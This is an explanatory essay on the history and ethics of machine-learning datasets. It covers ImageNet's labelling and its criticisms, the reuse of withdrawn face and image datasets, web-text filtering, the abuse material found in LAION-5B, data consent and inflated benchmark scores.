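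In the summer of 2008 the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks and pay people for each one they complete. ImageNet had no pictures that July, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. In total, 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. Workers saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition from WordNet and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on the pictures that contained the thing defined.

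Workers often disagreed, so several of them checked each picture. For each concept, at least ten workers voted on a first sample of pictures, and the team used these votes to estimate how far it could trust smaller numbers of votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. For each remaining picture, the team collected votes until it reached a fixed level of confidence, so harder concepts needed more votes. This procedure was more careful than majority rule, which is how Hanna and colleagues describe it. It guarded against carelessness, but it couldn't help when most workers shared the same wrong idea of what a Burmese cat looks like.

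### The thousand-category contest

Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean a much smaller part of it, the 1,000 categories used in a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. The organisers copied PASCAL's format of public training pictures and hidden test labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the categories. In the first year they drew them at random and threw out the obscure ones. In 2011 they added a task in which programs had to draw a box around the object, so they dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and about one category in eight has been a dog breed since.

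Each picture had one official label even if it showed several things, so a program could make five guesses and counted as right if any of them matched. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and penalising a program less for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a ship. All three rules ranked the entries in the same order. The scoring rule therefore seems to have mattered little here, unlike the choice of tasks in the language benchmarks that Dehghani and colleagues examined.

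The amount and variety of data mattered more. Li's slides report an experiment with up to 10,000 categories in which the performance ranking of two older methods, nearest neighbour and support vector machines, reversed as the number of categories grew. In 2012, a team from Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition.

| Year | Winning entry | Test pictures with no correct guess in five |
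|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, with hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, several neural networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, a neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, a neural network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet, a neural network | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2013 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *Introduction to Computer Vision* also puts a trained person's error at about 5%.

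The other five teams in 2012 had errors between 26.2% and 34.5%, so luck or a little extra tuning can't explain AlexNet's lead. Most entrants switched to neural networks the next year. *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of such contests, concludes that the ImageNet contest was a catalyst for the new methods and a good test of them, but didn't produce them. That seems right, because the type of network was already well known. But AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, and PASCAL's collection of about 20,000 pictures was too small to set them sensibly.

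### The people categories

The full dataset had 2,832 categories of people, but the contest used only three: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Few researchers paid much attention to the rest until September 2019, when Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology, and Trevor Paglen, an artist, published the essay *Excavating AI*. They found photos of a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob". Other categories were racist or sexual insults.

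Crawford and Paglen also released ImageNet Roulette, a website where people could upload photographs of themselves. The program found the face, drew a box around it and attached one of ImageNet's labels for people. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the site a provocation, and it succeeded as one. People could learn much less from it about the vision systems in use, because Crawford and Paglen trained it only on the part of ImageNet that researchers mostly ignored.

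Five days after the release, ImageNet's makers announced that they would remove about half of the pictures of people. In a reply printed in The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed this as a first step. The public attention may well have hurried the makers, but it probably didn't prompt their decision, because Crawford and Paglen mention in their essay that the people categories were already "down for maintenance".

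Yang and colleagues report that twelve graduate students did the filtering by flagging every category that was offensive or might offend if misapplied, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. The 1,593 flagged categories contained 600,040 pictures, and the remaining categories contained 577,244.

The makers then asked online workers how easily each remaining category brought a picture to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 categories averaged 4 or more. The makers had noticed that a search engine will find distinctive pictures even for a word that describes nothing visible. A search for "Bahamian", for instance, brings up people in traditional costume, and a program trained on the results learns to associate the word with the costume. They acknowledge that the test was imperfect. "Daughter" scored 5, perhaps because people with daughters pictured their own.

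Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined the cleaned version, released in 2021, in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*. They found 25,593 pictures from deleted categories still there under another label, and a "rapper" category containing only Black men. They object to reading a person's identity from a photograph at all. A woman holding a child may not be a mother, and nobody can see whether a person is a "stranger" without knowing to whom. ImageNet's makers partly agree. They ask whether "basketball player" should be "person interacting with a basketball", which would at least describe something visible in the photograph.

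Luccioni and Crawford also examined 65 models in a popular online library that were trained on the full ImageNet. Only one had used the cleaned version, though 20 dated from after its release. Many of the models came from companies with their own internal copies. ImageNet's makers had corrected the official dataset, but by then they no longer controlled which version most people trained on.

### Lyons's objections to *Excavating AI*

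Crawford and Paglen introduced their method with a different dataset, JAFFE, which contains photographs of ten Japanese women making facial expressions. They wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumed a fixed link between a person's face and their true feelings. Michael Lyons, one of the three people who made JAFFE, replied in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020) and *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021).

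Lyons explains that he and two psychologists took the JAFFE photographs in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how people perceive facial expressions. Sixty observers rated every picture for six emotions, and the files came with a warning that the expressions were always mixtures. The makers never claimed that the women in the photographs felt the emotions they posed. Lyons was surprised when other researchers later used JAFFE to train and compare programs, and by 2007 he was publicly questioning the value of doing so.

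Lyons also objects that Crawford and Paglen, who criticised ImageNet for using people's pictures without consent, showed the JAFFE women's faces in two art exhibitions without asking them. One woman's photograph ended up for sale at a picture agency. He says the journal that reprinted the essay had taken it off its website by mid-2021. The journal has also published a correction by Crawford and Paglen.

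Lyons was defending his own work, but he describes the dataset's documents in enough detail to make a convincing case about its purpose. His criticism doesn't affect what Crawford and Paglen found in ImageNet, since anyone could see the insulting labels. But it exposes a weakness in their method, because they inferred the makers' intentions from the finished collection and its later uses, and in JAFFE's case they got them wrong.

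### From archaeology to genealogy

Crawford and Paglen called their method an "archeology of datasets". They examined a collection layer by layer, from its hierarchy to its categories to its individual images, to infer what its makers had assumed. Hanna and colleagues consider this crucial but insufficient. Their alternative is genealogy, a history of how a dataset came to be made, which Denton and colleagues had proposed in 2020. The idea comes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, and it includes asking how the conditions of the time, such as the available tools and the expectations of funders and publishers, gave some people more say than others.

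ImageNet's category "job candidate" illustrates the difference. An archaeologist would point out that the category wrongly assumes a photograph can show whether a person is applying for a job. A genealogist would ask how the category got into a collection of pictures. The answer would involve a dictionary that happened to be available, a wish to cover everything, and workers who judged whether pictures fitted words they hadn't chosen.

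Hanna and colleagues read 15 texts for their history of ImageNet. Ten are by or about its makers, and five are by researchers who built on the work. They include research papers, recorded talks, Li's 2010 slides, a news article and a blog post. None is by a labeller, partly because labellers left almost no written record. Hanna and colleagues used discourse analysis, which means looking for what a set of texts repeatedly emphasises, justifies or leaves unexplained. They found three themes: the accumulation of data, the treatment of a picture's meaning as self-evident, and the invisibility of the labellers.

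### More data, and more ImageNets

Hanna and colleagues argue that collecting data became an end in itself after 2012. They cite two papers with the phrase "unreasonable effectiveness" in their titles. In one, Li and others showed that web images without careful labels could train a good classifier. In the other, researchers from Google and Carnegie Mellon complained that datasets had not kept pace with models. They used JFT, an internal Google collection of 300 million images, and achieved new state-of-the-art results.

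Researchers in other fields wanted an ImageNet too. MusicNet has 330 classical recordings with over a million labels that mark when each note sounds. ShapeNet is a collection of three-dimensional models arranged, like ImageNet, by WordNet's hierarchy. In 2018 a blog post announced that the "ImageNet moment" of language research had arrived. Hanna and colleagues think that having a large labelled dataset had become a point of pride and a sign that a field had matured.

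These passages show great enthusiasm for data, but "an end in itself" seems too strong. The researchers wanted more data because it raised their scores. In the 2012 contest, for example, the AlexNet team cut its error from 16.4% to 15.3% by adding training pictures from the rest of ImageNet.

The argument is more convincing on what happens when people treat every fault as a shortage of data. In 2020 a vision model turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun attributed this to the model's training data, while the AI researcher Timnit Gebru pointed to broader criticism of how people build and use such systems. Hanna and colleagues observe that if the solution is always more data, only organisations that already have enormous collections can provide it. Google's JFT dataset is a good example, since outsiders couldn't use it to check or improve anything.

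### Whether a picture's meaning is obvious

Hanna and colleagues support the second theme with the language of the 2009 paper. Deng and colleagues wrote of the "accuracy" of search results and asked workers to "verify" pictures, as though each picture had one true description. In talks, Li justified the project by describing how easily people recognise what they see. Her examples were small children, who recognise thousands of things without lessons, and students in an experiment, who could describe a scene after a fraction of a second. Li told an audience that one of these students was "not special", and people laughed. Hanna and colleagues take her remark to imply that anybody would see the same thing, which leaves out how much a person's life affects what they notice.

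The slides complicate this reading, because the makers evidently knew that meaning could be a problem. Li warned there that words are ambiguous, giving the example of "keyboard", which can also mean a board with hooks for keys. The team found that some workers weren't reading the definitions, so it added a quiz on them. It also let workers report concepts that no picture could show. The makers treated meaning as a matter of quality control, which they could solve with better instructions and more votes.

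For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) asked 20 wildlife experts to check the labels on pictures of wild animals, which make up 27% of the contest's categories. The experts examined 13,450 pictures from the validation set, the labelled pictures that researchers use to compare models, and judged 12.3% of the labels to be wrong, including 7% of those for birds and 27% of those for reptiles. Only two of the 50 pictures labelled as black-footed ferrets, a rare nocturnal species, showed one. Luccioni and Rolnick blame the errors mostly on the inexperience of the photographers who captioned the pictures and the workers who checked them.

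When ImageNet's makers did their own check, Russakovsky and colleagues looked at 1,500 test pictures and found only five errors. The makers had split the test and validation pictures at random from one pool, so if the wildlife experts are right, the check should have found about 50 errors in the wild animal pictures alone. Most likely, the checkers didn't know animals such as ferrets well enough to spot a wrong label, however carefully they looked.

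The experts also found a geographic bias in the choice of animals. The only eagle category is the bald eagle, and 60% of the 25 bird species with their own category live in the United States, which is home to only 8.4% of the world's bird species.

Some of ImageNet's faults come from WordNet, the dictionary that supplied its categories. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes the category "sunglass", which WordNet defines as a lens for starting fires. Its pictures show sunglasses, which already had their own category. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are also separate categories, though hardly anyone now distinguishes them. Kisel and colleagues estimate that between 15% and 21% of the validation pictures show things from several categories, so the one official label on each isn't the only correct answer.

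They also compared earlier attempts to correct the labels. About 57% of the validation pictures had been reviewed by more than one study, and the studies disagreed on roughly four in ten of those. Some of the disagreement arises because one study may allow several labels where another allows one. Where the studies agreed, about 94% of the original labels were right. So most of ImageNet's labels are fine, but even careful people can't agree on a sizeable minority of the pictures. This is better evidence for the second theme than the makers' choice of words.

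The errors also make the best scores harder to interpret. Mislabelled wild animals make up about 3.3% of the validation pictures, yet the 2017 winner had an error rate of only 2.25% on test pictures from the same pool. For some animals, the winner must have included the mistaken label among its five guesses, so the later programs had partly learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

### The labellers

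The third theme is the easiest to confirm. ImageNet's makers didn't publish what they paid the 49,000 workers, which countries most of them lived in, or anything else about who they were. Li called the workers a "godsend" and the makers called them heroes, but no worker appears by name. Hanna and colleagues connect this with the second theme, reasoning that if everyone sees the same thing in a picture, workers are interchangeable and there is no reason to record who they were.

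ImageNet's makers did consider the workers' position. Li asks on one slide, "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" and answers on the next ones with a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. According to Hanna and colleagues, the survey found that most did the work for extra cash on top of a full-time job and earned less than $100 a week from it. This suggests that most didn't depend heavily on the work, but it doesn't show whether the pay was fair.

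Leaving out the workers' countries is harder to excuse than leaving out their names. Naming 49,000 people would have been impractical, and few scientists name everyone they pay for routine work. Luccioni and Rolnick note that "kite" means different birds in different dialects of English, so someone who knew where the workers lived could guess which bird they meant.

### From assumptions to effects

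Discourse analysis can show what people took for granted, but not what their models did as a result. Hanna and colleagues show that ImageNet's makers treated labellers as interchangeable, but not that a model trained on other people's labels would behave differently. Luccioni and Crawford don't test whether the 64 models trained on other versions of ImageNet treat anyone worse than the one trained on the cleaned version. They also had no way to find out how many commercial systems had used the data.

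Researchers can test such effects by changing one choice and training the same model again. They have done this kind of work on ImageNet's rankings, using new test sets and a deliberately different dataset called ImageNot, but much less on the assumptions that interest the critics.

Privacy is one exception. In 2022 some of ImageNet's makers used a commercial face detector, with people checking the results, and found 562,626 faces in the contest pictures. At least one face appeared in 17% of the pictures, nearly all of which were there to illustrate something other than a person. The makers blurred the faces and tested recognition methods on the blurred pictures, and accuracy fell only marginally, according to Luccioni and Crawford. The team would have had more trouble finding the faces automatically in 2009, but object recognition had never depended much on visible faces.

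## How datasets are reused, copied and kept alive after withdrawal

After ImageNet's makers cleaned up its pictures of people, most developers went on training models with other copies. Many datasets have a similar history. Researchers adopt a dataset made for another purpose, crop or relabel it, and publish the result for others to adopt. After a few rounds, the original makers no longer know who has which version.

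### How unevenly researchers use datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured dataset reuse in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website created by Facebook's AI researchers that recorded which papers used which datasets and for what task, such as translation or face recognition. Anyone could add an entry, and software searched for more papers. The first analysis covers 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks.

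The study measured how unevenly researchers use the datasets available for a task by calculating the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is the average difference in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use. Suppose a task has four datasets and 20 papers, each of which uses one dataset. If five papers use each dataset, the coefficient is 0, and if all 20 use the same one, it is 1. If the datasets are used by 13, 3, 3 and 1 papers, the six possible pairs differ by 10, 10, 12, 0, 2 and 2, or 6 on average. The average use is 5 papers per dataset, so the coefficient is 6 divided by twice 5, or 0.6.

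By 2020 the median coefficient for real tasks was also 0.60. Adjusted for each task's size and age, the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015.

The coefficient can rise even if researchers aren't leaving other datasets for the most popular ones. Suppose four datasets have 130, 30, 30 and 10 users, which again gives 0.6. If people then release four more datasets that get one user each, the coefficient rises to 0.8, although nobody has switched. Something like this may have happened, because researchers kept making datasets for their own tasks but used them less than borrowed ones.

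| Type of task | Share of uses that involve a dataset made for another task (median) | Share of datasets made for the task itself (median) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Image generation is an extreme case. Only 7.5% of the papers on it tested their models on datasets made for generating images.

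Language researchers borrowed datasets much less, and their dataset use was becoming concentrated more slowly, if at all. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to collect and label than images, or that larger communities may find it easier to sustain their own datasets, but they couldn't determine the cause. Their figures stop in 2020, before language research came to depend so heavily on a few collections of web text.

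Borrowing can be harmless. Some researchers add new labels that suit the new task, while others use the dataset as it is, and the figures don't distinguish between the two. But a dataset can end up being used for something far removed from its original purpose. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) summarises the historian Joanna Radin's account of the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset. The data come from medical research on a Native American community, and that research had not significantly reduced diabetes or obesity there. Machine-learning researchers have used the dataset thousands of times as a practice problem.

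Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses that Koch and colleagues analysed, with each dataset assigned to the institution of its paper's last author. According to *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners*, in Communications of the ACM, eight datasets each appeared in more than 500 papers, while most appeared in fewer than ten. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets were funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Those four accounted for about a third of use.

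Koch and colleagues didn't test how far these institutions and funders steer research, but their results suggest a limit to what reforms such as the NeurIPS datasets track can achieve, because researchers were already making plenty of datasets that few others used. Koch and colleagues also propose paying people at poorer institutions to make good datasets. That would give researchers more choice, but those who need to beat a published score would still have a reason to pick the dataset with the most published scores.

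### Faces that stayed in use

Microsoft built MS-Celeb-1M, which has pictures of 100,000 people, for a face-recognition contest. Microsoft took many of the pictures from the web, and people the *Financial Times* contacted said they hadn't given permission. DukeMTMC consists of video recorded on Duke University's campus for testing programs that follow a person from one camera to another. The makers withdrew both datasets in 2019 after critics investigated how the data had been collected and who was using it.

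Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced the use of two withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. They examined 946 papers that cited these, the older Labeled Faces in the Wild, or something derived from any of the three. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in 2020 papers. If the sample is typical, the full numbers for that year would be about 270 and 365. Even these are probably too low, because they kept finding derived datasets that weren't on their list. In a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, many of them at leading conferences.

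Some of these projects must have begun before the withdrawals, since a paper can easily take a year to appear. The counts also can't show whether use stopped later. But much of the data was still easy to get. Anyone could download MS-Celeb-1M from two public archives, and 20 collections of code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, still offered face-recognition models trained on it. The team found no remaining copy of the original Duke videos, but two derived datasets still contained images from them. Most researchers had already been using derived versions. The most popular version of the Duke data was a set of cropped pictures for recognising the same person in different places.

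The makers had also done little to explain the withdrawals. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website contained only filler text. One of the makers of the Duke dataset apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with people, but the apology didn't appear on the dataset's own page, which had stopped loading. A student who downloaded a derived version from GitHub may never have learned that anything was wrong, so continued use isn't good evidence that researchers didn't care.

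Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three face datasets, counting types of trained model as well as datasets. About half made a new application possible. One, for instance, added masks to the photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that programs could learn to recognise people who cover their faces. Seven added labels, including race, gender and "attractiveness".

Licences did little to control any of this. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but 18 of 21 GitHub collections with models trained on it permitted commercial use. Peng and colleagues quote an online discussion in which one person wrote that everyone assumes dataset licences don't cover models trained on the data, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". They call this evidence anecdotal and don't say whether the practice is legal.

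A dataset's success can also make it more worrying. The best program tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild was right 84.5% of the time in 2010, when few people would have wanted to sell one. By 2021 the best score was 99.9%. Companies submitted only 3 of the 38 results added to the benchmark's website before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019 a disclaimer appeared on the site stating that the results didn't show that a program was fit for commercial use.

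Peng and colleagues want dataset makers to maintain their datasets after release and to state clearly when and why they have withdrawn one. Conferences could ask authors to check whether their data has been withdrawn. At the time, it could be hard even to tell which dataset a paper had used, and the team could not do so for 42 of 446 citations. Some dataset makers told them that extra duties would discourage work that already earned little credit. That objection is reasonable, but keeping a page online to ask people to stop using a dataset and explain why takes very little work.

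Crawford and Paglen pointed out that deleting a dataset entirely prevents later researchers from studying what influenced working systems. One alternative is to discourage use but leave the data available. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of the Boston house prices dataset, which remains public so that people can reproduce old results and study its social bias. Leaving data available is much easier to justify for a table of house prices than for photographs of people who never agreed to appear in them.

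### The descendants of Tiny Images

Researchers at MIT and New York University explained why they withdrew their dataset 80 Million Tiny Images. They had started it in 2006 by taking more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, the word database that also supplied ImageNet's categories. A program downloaded whatever pictures search engines returned for each noun and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. About 23% of the pictures contained people.

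Nobody seems to have examined the labels closely before *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020), which found racist and sexist slurs used as categories. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 pictures carried one racist slur and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Prabhu and Birhane call the inheritance of such labels from the dictionary the "WordNet effect". They also found it in a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent, which still contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories of people that ImageNet's makers had marked for removal.

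The press reported the findings, and within days the makers took Tiny Images offline for good. In a statement printed in The Next Web (2020), they apologised and blamed the automatic collection of images using nouns from WordNet. They didn't think checking the images by hand would work, because there were too many and each was too small to make out reliably. They asked everyone to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

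By the time 80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn, well-known datasets had been built from it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 of its pictures. Other researchers had labelled these afresh, so the slurs in the original labels didn't carry over. The pictures were still used without permission, although this hardly matters for CIFAR-10's frogs and birds. Both datasets are still in heavy use. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) reviewed 56 papers on ways of altering training images and found that the most used datasets were ImageNet's thousand-category version, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, in that order.

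Other datasets derived from Tiny Images are closer to the original. *HALO* (2025), a paper on recognising images unlike those a model was trained on, uses 500,000 extra training pictures that an earlier team selected from Tiny Images with a program. The stated reason for using this selection is consistency. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) mentions that the makers of Tiny Images withdrew it on ethical grounds, and then uses a cleaned set of 300,000 random pictures from it, as earlier papers had done. If the cleaning left people in, roughly 69,000 of those pictures would show a person.

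Here the researchers evidently did know about the withdrawal. Any other set of random pictures might have worked equally well for training, but the researchers would have had to rerun all the older methods on it to show whether a better score came from the new method or the new pictures.

### From Common Crawl to language models

Language models need more text than anyone could collect for a single project. The largest companies have their own crawlers, but most other developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a small California nonprofit has been building since 2008. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed its director and main engineer. Gil Elbaz founded the organisation after leaving Google because he worried that Google's data would give it a "monopoly of innovation". He intended the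 archive for small companies and researchers, years before anybody trained large language models. Common Crawl later supplied most of the text for OpenAI's GPT-3.

The raw archive is full of menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and hate speech, so developers filter it or, more often, use a version somebody else has filtered. One of the most popular is C4, which Google made using rules such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark and dropping every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

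*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) audited C4 and examined the pages that the word list had removed. In a sample of 100,000 of them, only about 31% were largely sexual. The rest included pages on medicine, science and law. The researchers also used a program to guess each page's dialect of English. It estimated that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. This gap is too large to dismiss, although the program had learned dialects from tweets and may be unreliable on longer pages.

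The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read 50 discarded pages with the words "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or not sexual. Most were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch, but a large minority were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

Developers reuse filtering rules as well as text. Most of the training text for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, comes from Common Crawl, and its developers filtered it with rules from DCLM, an earlier project. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers adapted rules from C4 and from Gopher, an earlier language model, and also removed profanity. Developers sometimes test inherited rules instead of reusing them out of habit. The Olmo developers tested one set and found that only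 two of its rules improved the data.

Many filters now score each page by how closely it resembles text considered good. For one collection, Pile-CC, the good examples were pages shared on Reddit and upvoted at least three times. Filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), though presumably nobody chose that as a goal.

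The filters discard a lot of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tried to reproduce the filters of RefinedWeb, another popular collection, and was left with only 13% of the text. It also found that training was surprisingly resilient to text the filters would have rejected. If so, developers have less reason to accept a quality filter that removes much of the text written in a dialect. They may still want to remove abuse for other reasons, but a list of rude words is a poor way to find it.

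Even researchers who want to work differently have trouble giving up a widely used data source. BigScience, a large collaboration in 2021 and 2022, wanted to build models that were more open and multilingual than those of the leading companies. Baack reports that it still included filtered Common Crawl text because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models.

### The abuse material in LAION-5B

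Common Crawl was also the source for LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to online images, each with accompanying text. The nonprofit LAION assembled it from web data up to September 2022, and developers used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included known images of child sexual abuse. The researchers had compared digital fingerprints of the images with those in databases of known abuse material, without viewing any of it. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, 1,008 of which outside experts had confirmed.

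LAION withdrew the dataset at once. LAION (2024) complains that it heard of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before they came out, although the Stanford team had known of the problem for weeks or months. It had tried to filter out such material before the first release, and it concedes that filters alone aren't reliable enough. For a cleaned version, released in August 2024, it obtained about 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations, compared them with fingerprints it had made in 2023 of the dataset's images, and removed 2,236 links as a result. It also removed tens of millions of other links that its programs rated as probably unsafe.

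LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links no longer worked. But the figure covers only material that those organisations already knew about, and the amount they had not catalogued is unknown.

People who hold an older copy can compare it with the new list and delete any links missing from the new one. The comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse material, because tens of millions are missing. This method fixes old copies of the dataset, but not models that developers have already trained. The Stanford team recommended that companies stop distributing such models where feasible. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, around the time of the re-release.

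The Stanford researchers could find the images only because LAION had published its list. No outsider can check Google's internal JFT collection this way, and it may well have problems of its own. If critics can examine only open datasets, the scandals will all involve open datasets, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. But publishing the list also put the links on many people's computers, where LAION couldn't delete them.

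### Who said no, and to whom

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have paid more attention to whether the owners of web data agreed to its use. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audited CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions, looking for restrictions in places such as copyright notices, watermarks and the information stored inside image files. The images found by each search overlapped very little, so a developer who checks only one place will miss most of the refusals. Websites also have conflicting rules. Their terms of service may forbid something allowed by robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers where they may go.

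Even clear refusals are hard to enforce once text has spread to other sites. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), researchers filtered FineWeb-Edu, a subset of Common Crawl, to remove every page whose website blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. They then searched the remaining pages for long passages from three sites, including *The New York Times*, and still found some.

*RefinedGAW* (2026) presents a collection of German academic web pages gathered since 2012, when website owners had no machine-readable way to opt out of text mining. Its makers weren't sure that European law lets them republish the text, so they released an index of addresses and a tool that downloads each page only if the site currently permits it. Owners can therefore change their minds, but two researchers who build the collection a year apart may get different texts, which would make their results harder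 to compare.

Another option is to train only on text that anyone may copy. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Its makers used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, trained with a similar amount of computation. The Llama models were old by then, so the result doesn't show that developers could train a leading model without the rest of the web.

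The European Union's AI Act requires companies that have released a general-purpose model since August 2025 to publish a summary of what they trained it on. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to describe their training datasets. Neither law makes companies publish the data itself, so an outsider may learn which big collections a company used but usually can't find out whether a particular photograph was included.

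### Datasets made from other datasets

Developers now also train models on text that other models have written. This is especially common in post-training, when developers take a model that has already learned from web text and train it further on example questions with good answers. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), wholly new post-training data is scarce, and people make most new open post-training datasets by rewording or combining older ones, or by collecting a stronger model's answers.

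Datasets can also inherit faults from the datasets they reuse. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) mapped which datasets had absorbed which others and looked for benchmark questions among them. Two collections of mathematics problems included questions from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of very hard problems, with leakage rates of 79% and 58%. A third dataset, Caco-1.3M, used both collections and had a leakage rate of 38%, apparently without its makers noticing. A model trained on Caco-1.3M will therefore get an inflated score on Omni-MATH.

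A family tree of datasets at least makes such problems easier to find, because a developer can check a dataset's ancestors without searching every example in it. This works only where people say which sources they used. A reworded question is also much harder to recognise than a copied photograph.

### What reuse is good for

Almost all researchers in the field depend on other people's data. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* notes that making a dataset from scratch can be tedious, and that most researchers cannot get some kinds of data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, at any price. Koch and colleagues point out that when a rich institution pays for the collecting and labelling, small laboratories can take part too. They also think a community has to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good.

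People learn a lot about a dataset by using it for years. Wildlife experts know how many of ImageNet's ferret images are mislabelled, and C4's users can look up what its word list removed. A new dataset will also have mistakes, but its first users won't know what they are. This is probably the best argument for staying with an old dataset, but it only holds when researchers read what others have found. Many of them download a copy of a copy, which often comes without the original licence, let alone the list of known faults.

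## Why the best reported score is usually too high

The highest of many scores on a benchmark usually overstates how good the winning method is, even if everyone was honest and careful. This effect, the winner's curse, gets its name from auctions for oil leases. Each company estimated how much oil lay under a piece of land, and the highest bid tended to come from a company that had overestimated.

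Some machine-learning researchers use the same phrase for a habit of valuing wins over understanding. The habit and the statistical effect often occur together, but they need different remedies. Even if researchers tuned every baseline perfectly, record scores would still be inflated if the test sets were small. Unlimited test data would remove the luck, but researchers could still mistake the benefits of tuning for those of a new idea.

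### A culture of winning

D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek, Ali Rahimi and Alex Wiltschko applied the term "winner's curse" to research culture in a short position paper for ICLR in 2018. They argued that scores had improved faster than experimental rigour, and that this had sometimes slowed the growth of knowledge. They cited re-tests in which older methods, once properly tuned, did about as well as newer ones.

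Incentives are one proposed explanation. Authors get credit for beating the best published score, so they are tempted to treat an experiment as a contest and stop once the new method is ahead. They also have more reason to tune the new method than the baseline, because a stronger baseline would shrink the reported gain. Finding out why the new method works takes time, and a rival may publish first.

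Sculley, Snoek, Rahimi and Wiltschko wanted authors to tune their baselines as thoroughly as their own methods and to run ablation studies. They also wanted every paper to include at least one negative result, a case where the new method does no better than the old one. No method is best at everything, so an author who reports only wins probably hasn't looked very hard. An author could satisfy this rule with a trivial failure, but readers would still learn something about where the method stops working. Their paper is an opinion piece with examples and doesn't estimate how much knowledge the field has lost.

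Sculley has since defended contests. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways of testing models no longer work well for generative AI, partly because a generative model can produce almost any output and there is often no single right answer to compare it with. The two positions are compatible. In a well-run contest all the entrants tune their own methods, so nobody can win by tuning a rival's method poorly, but the highest of many scores is still partly luck.

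### How much luck adds to the highest score

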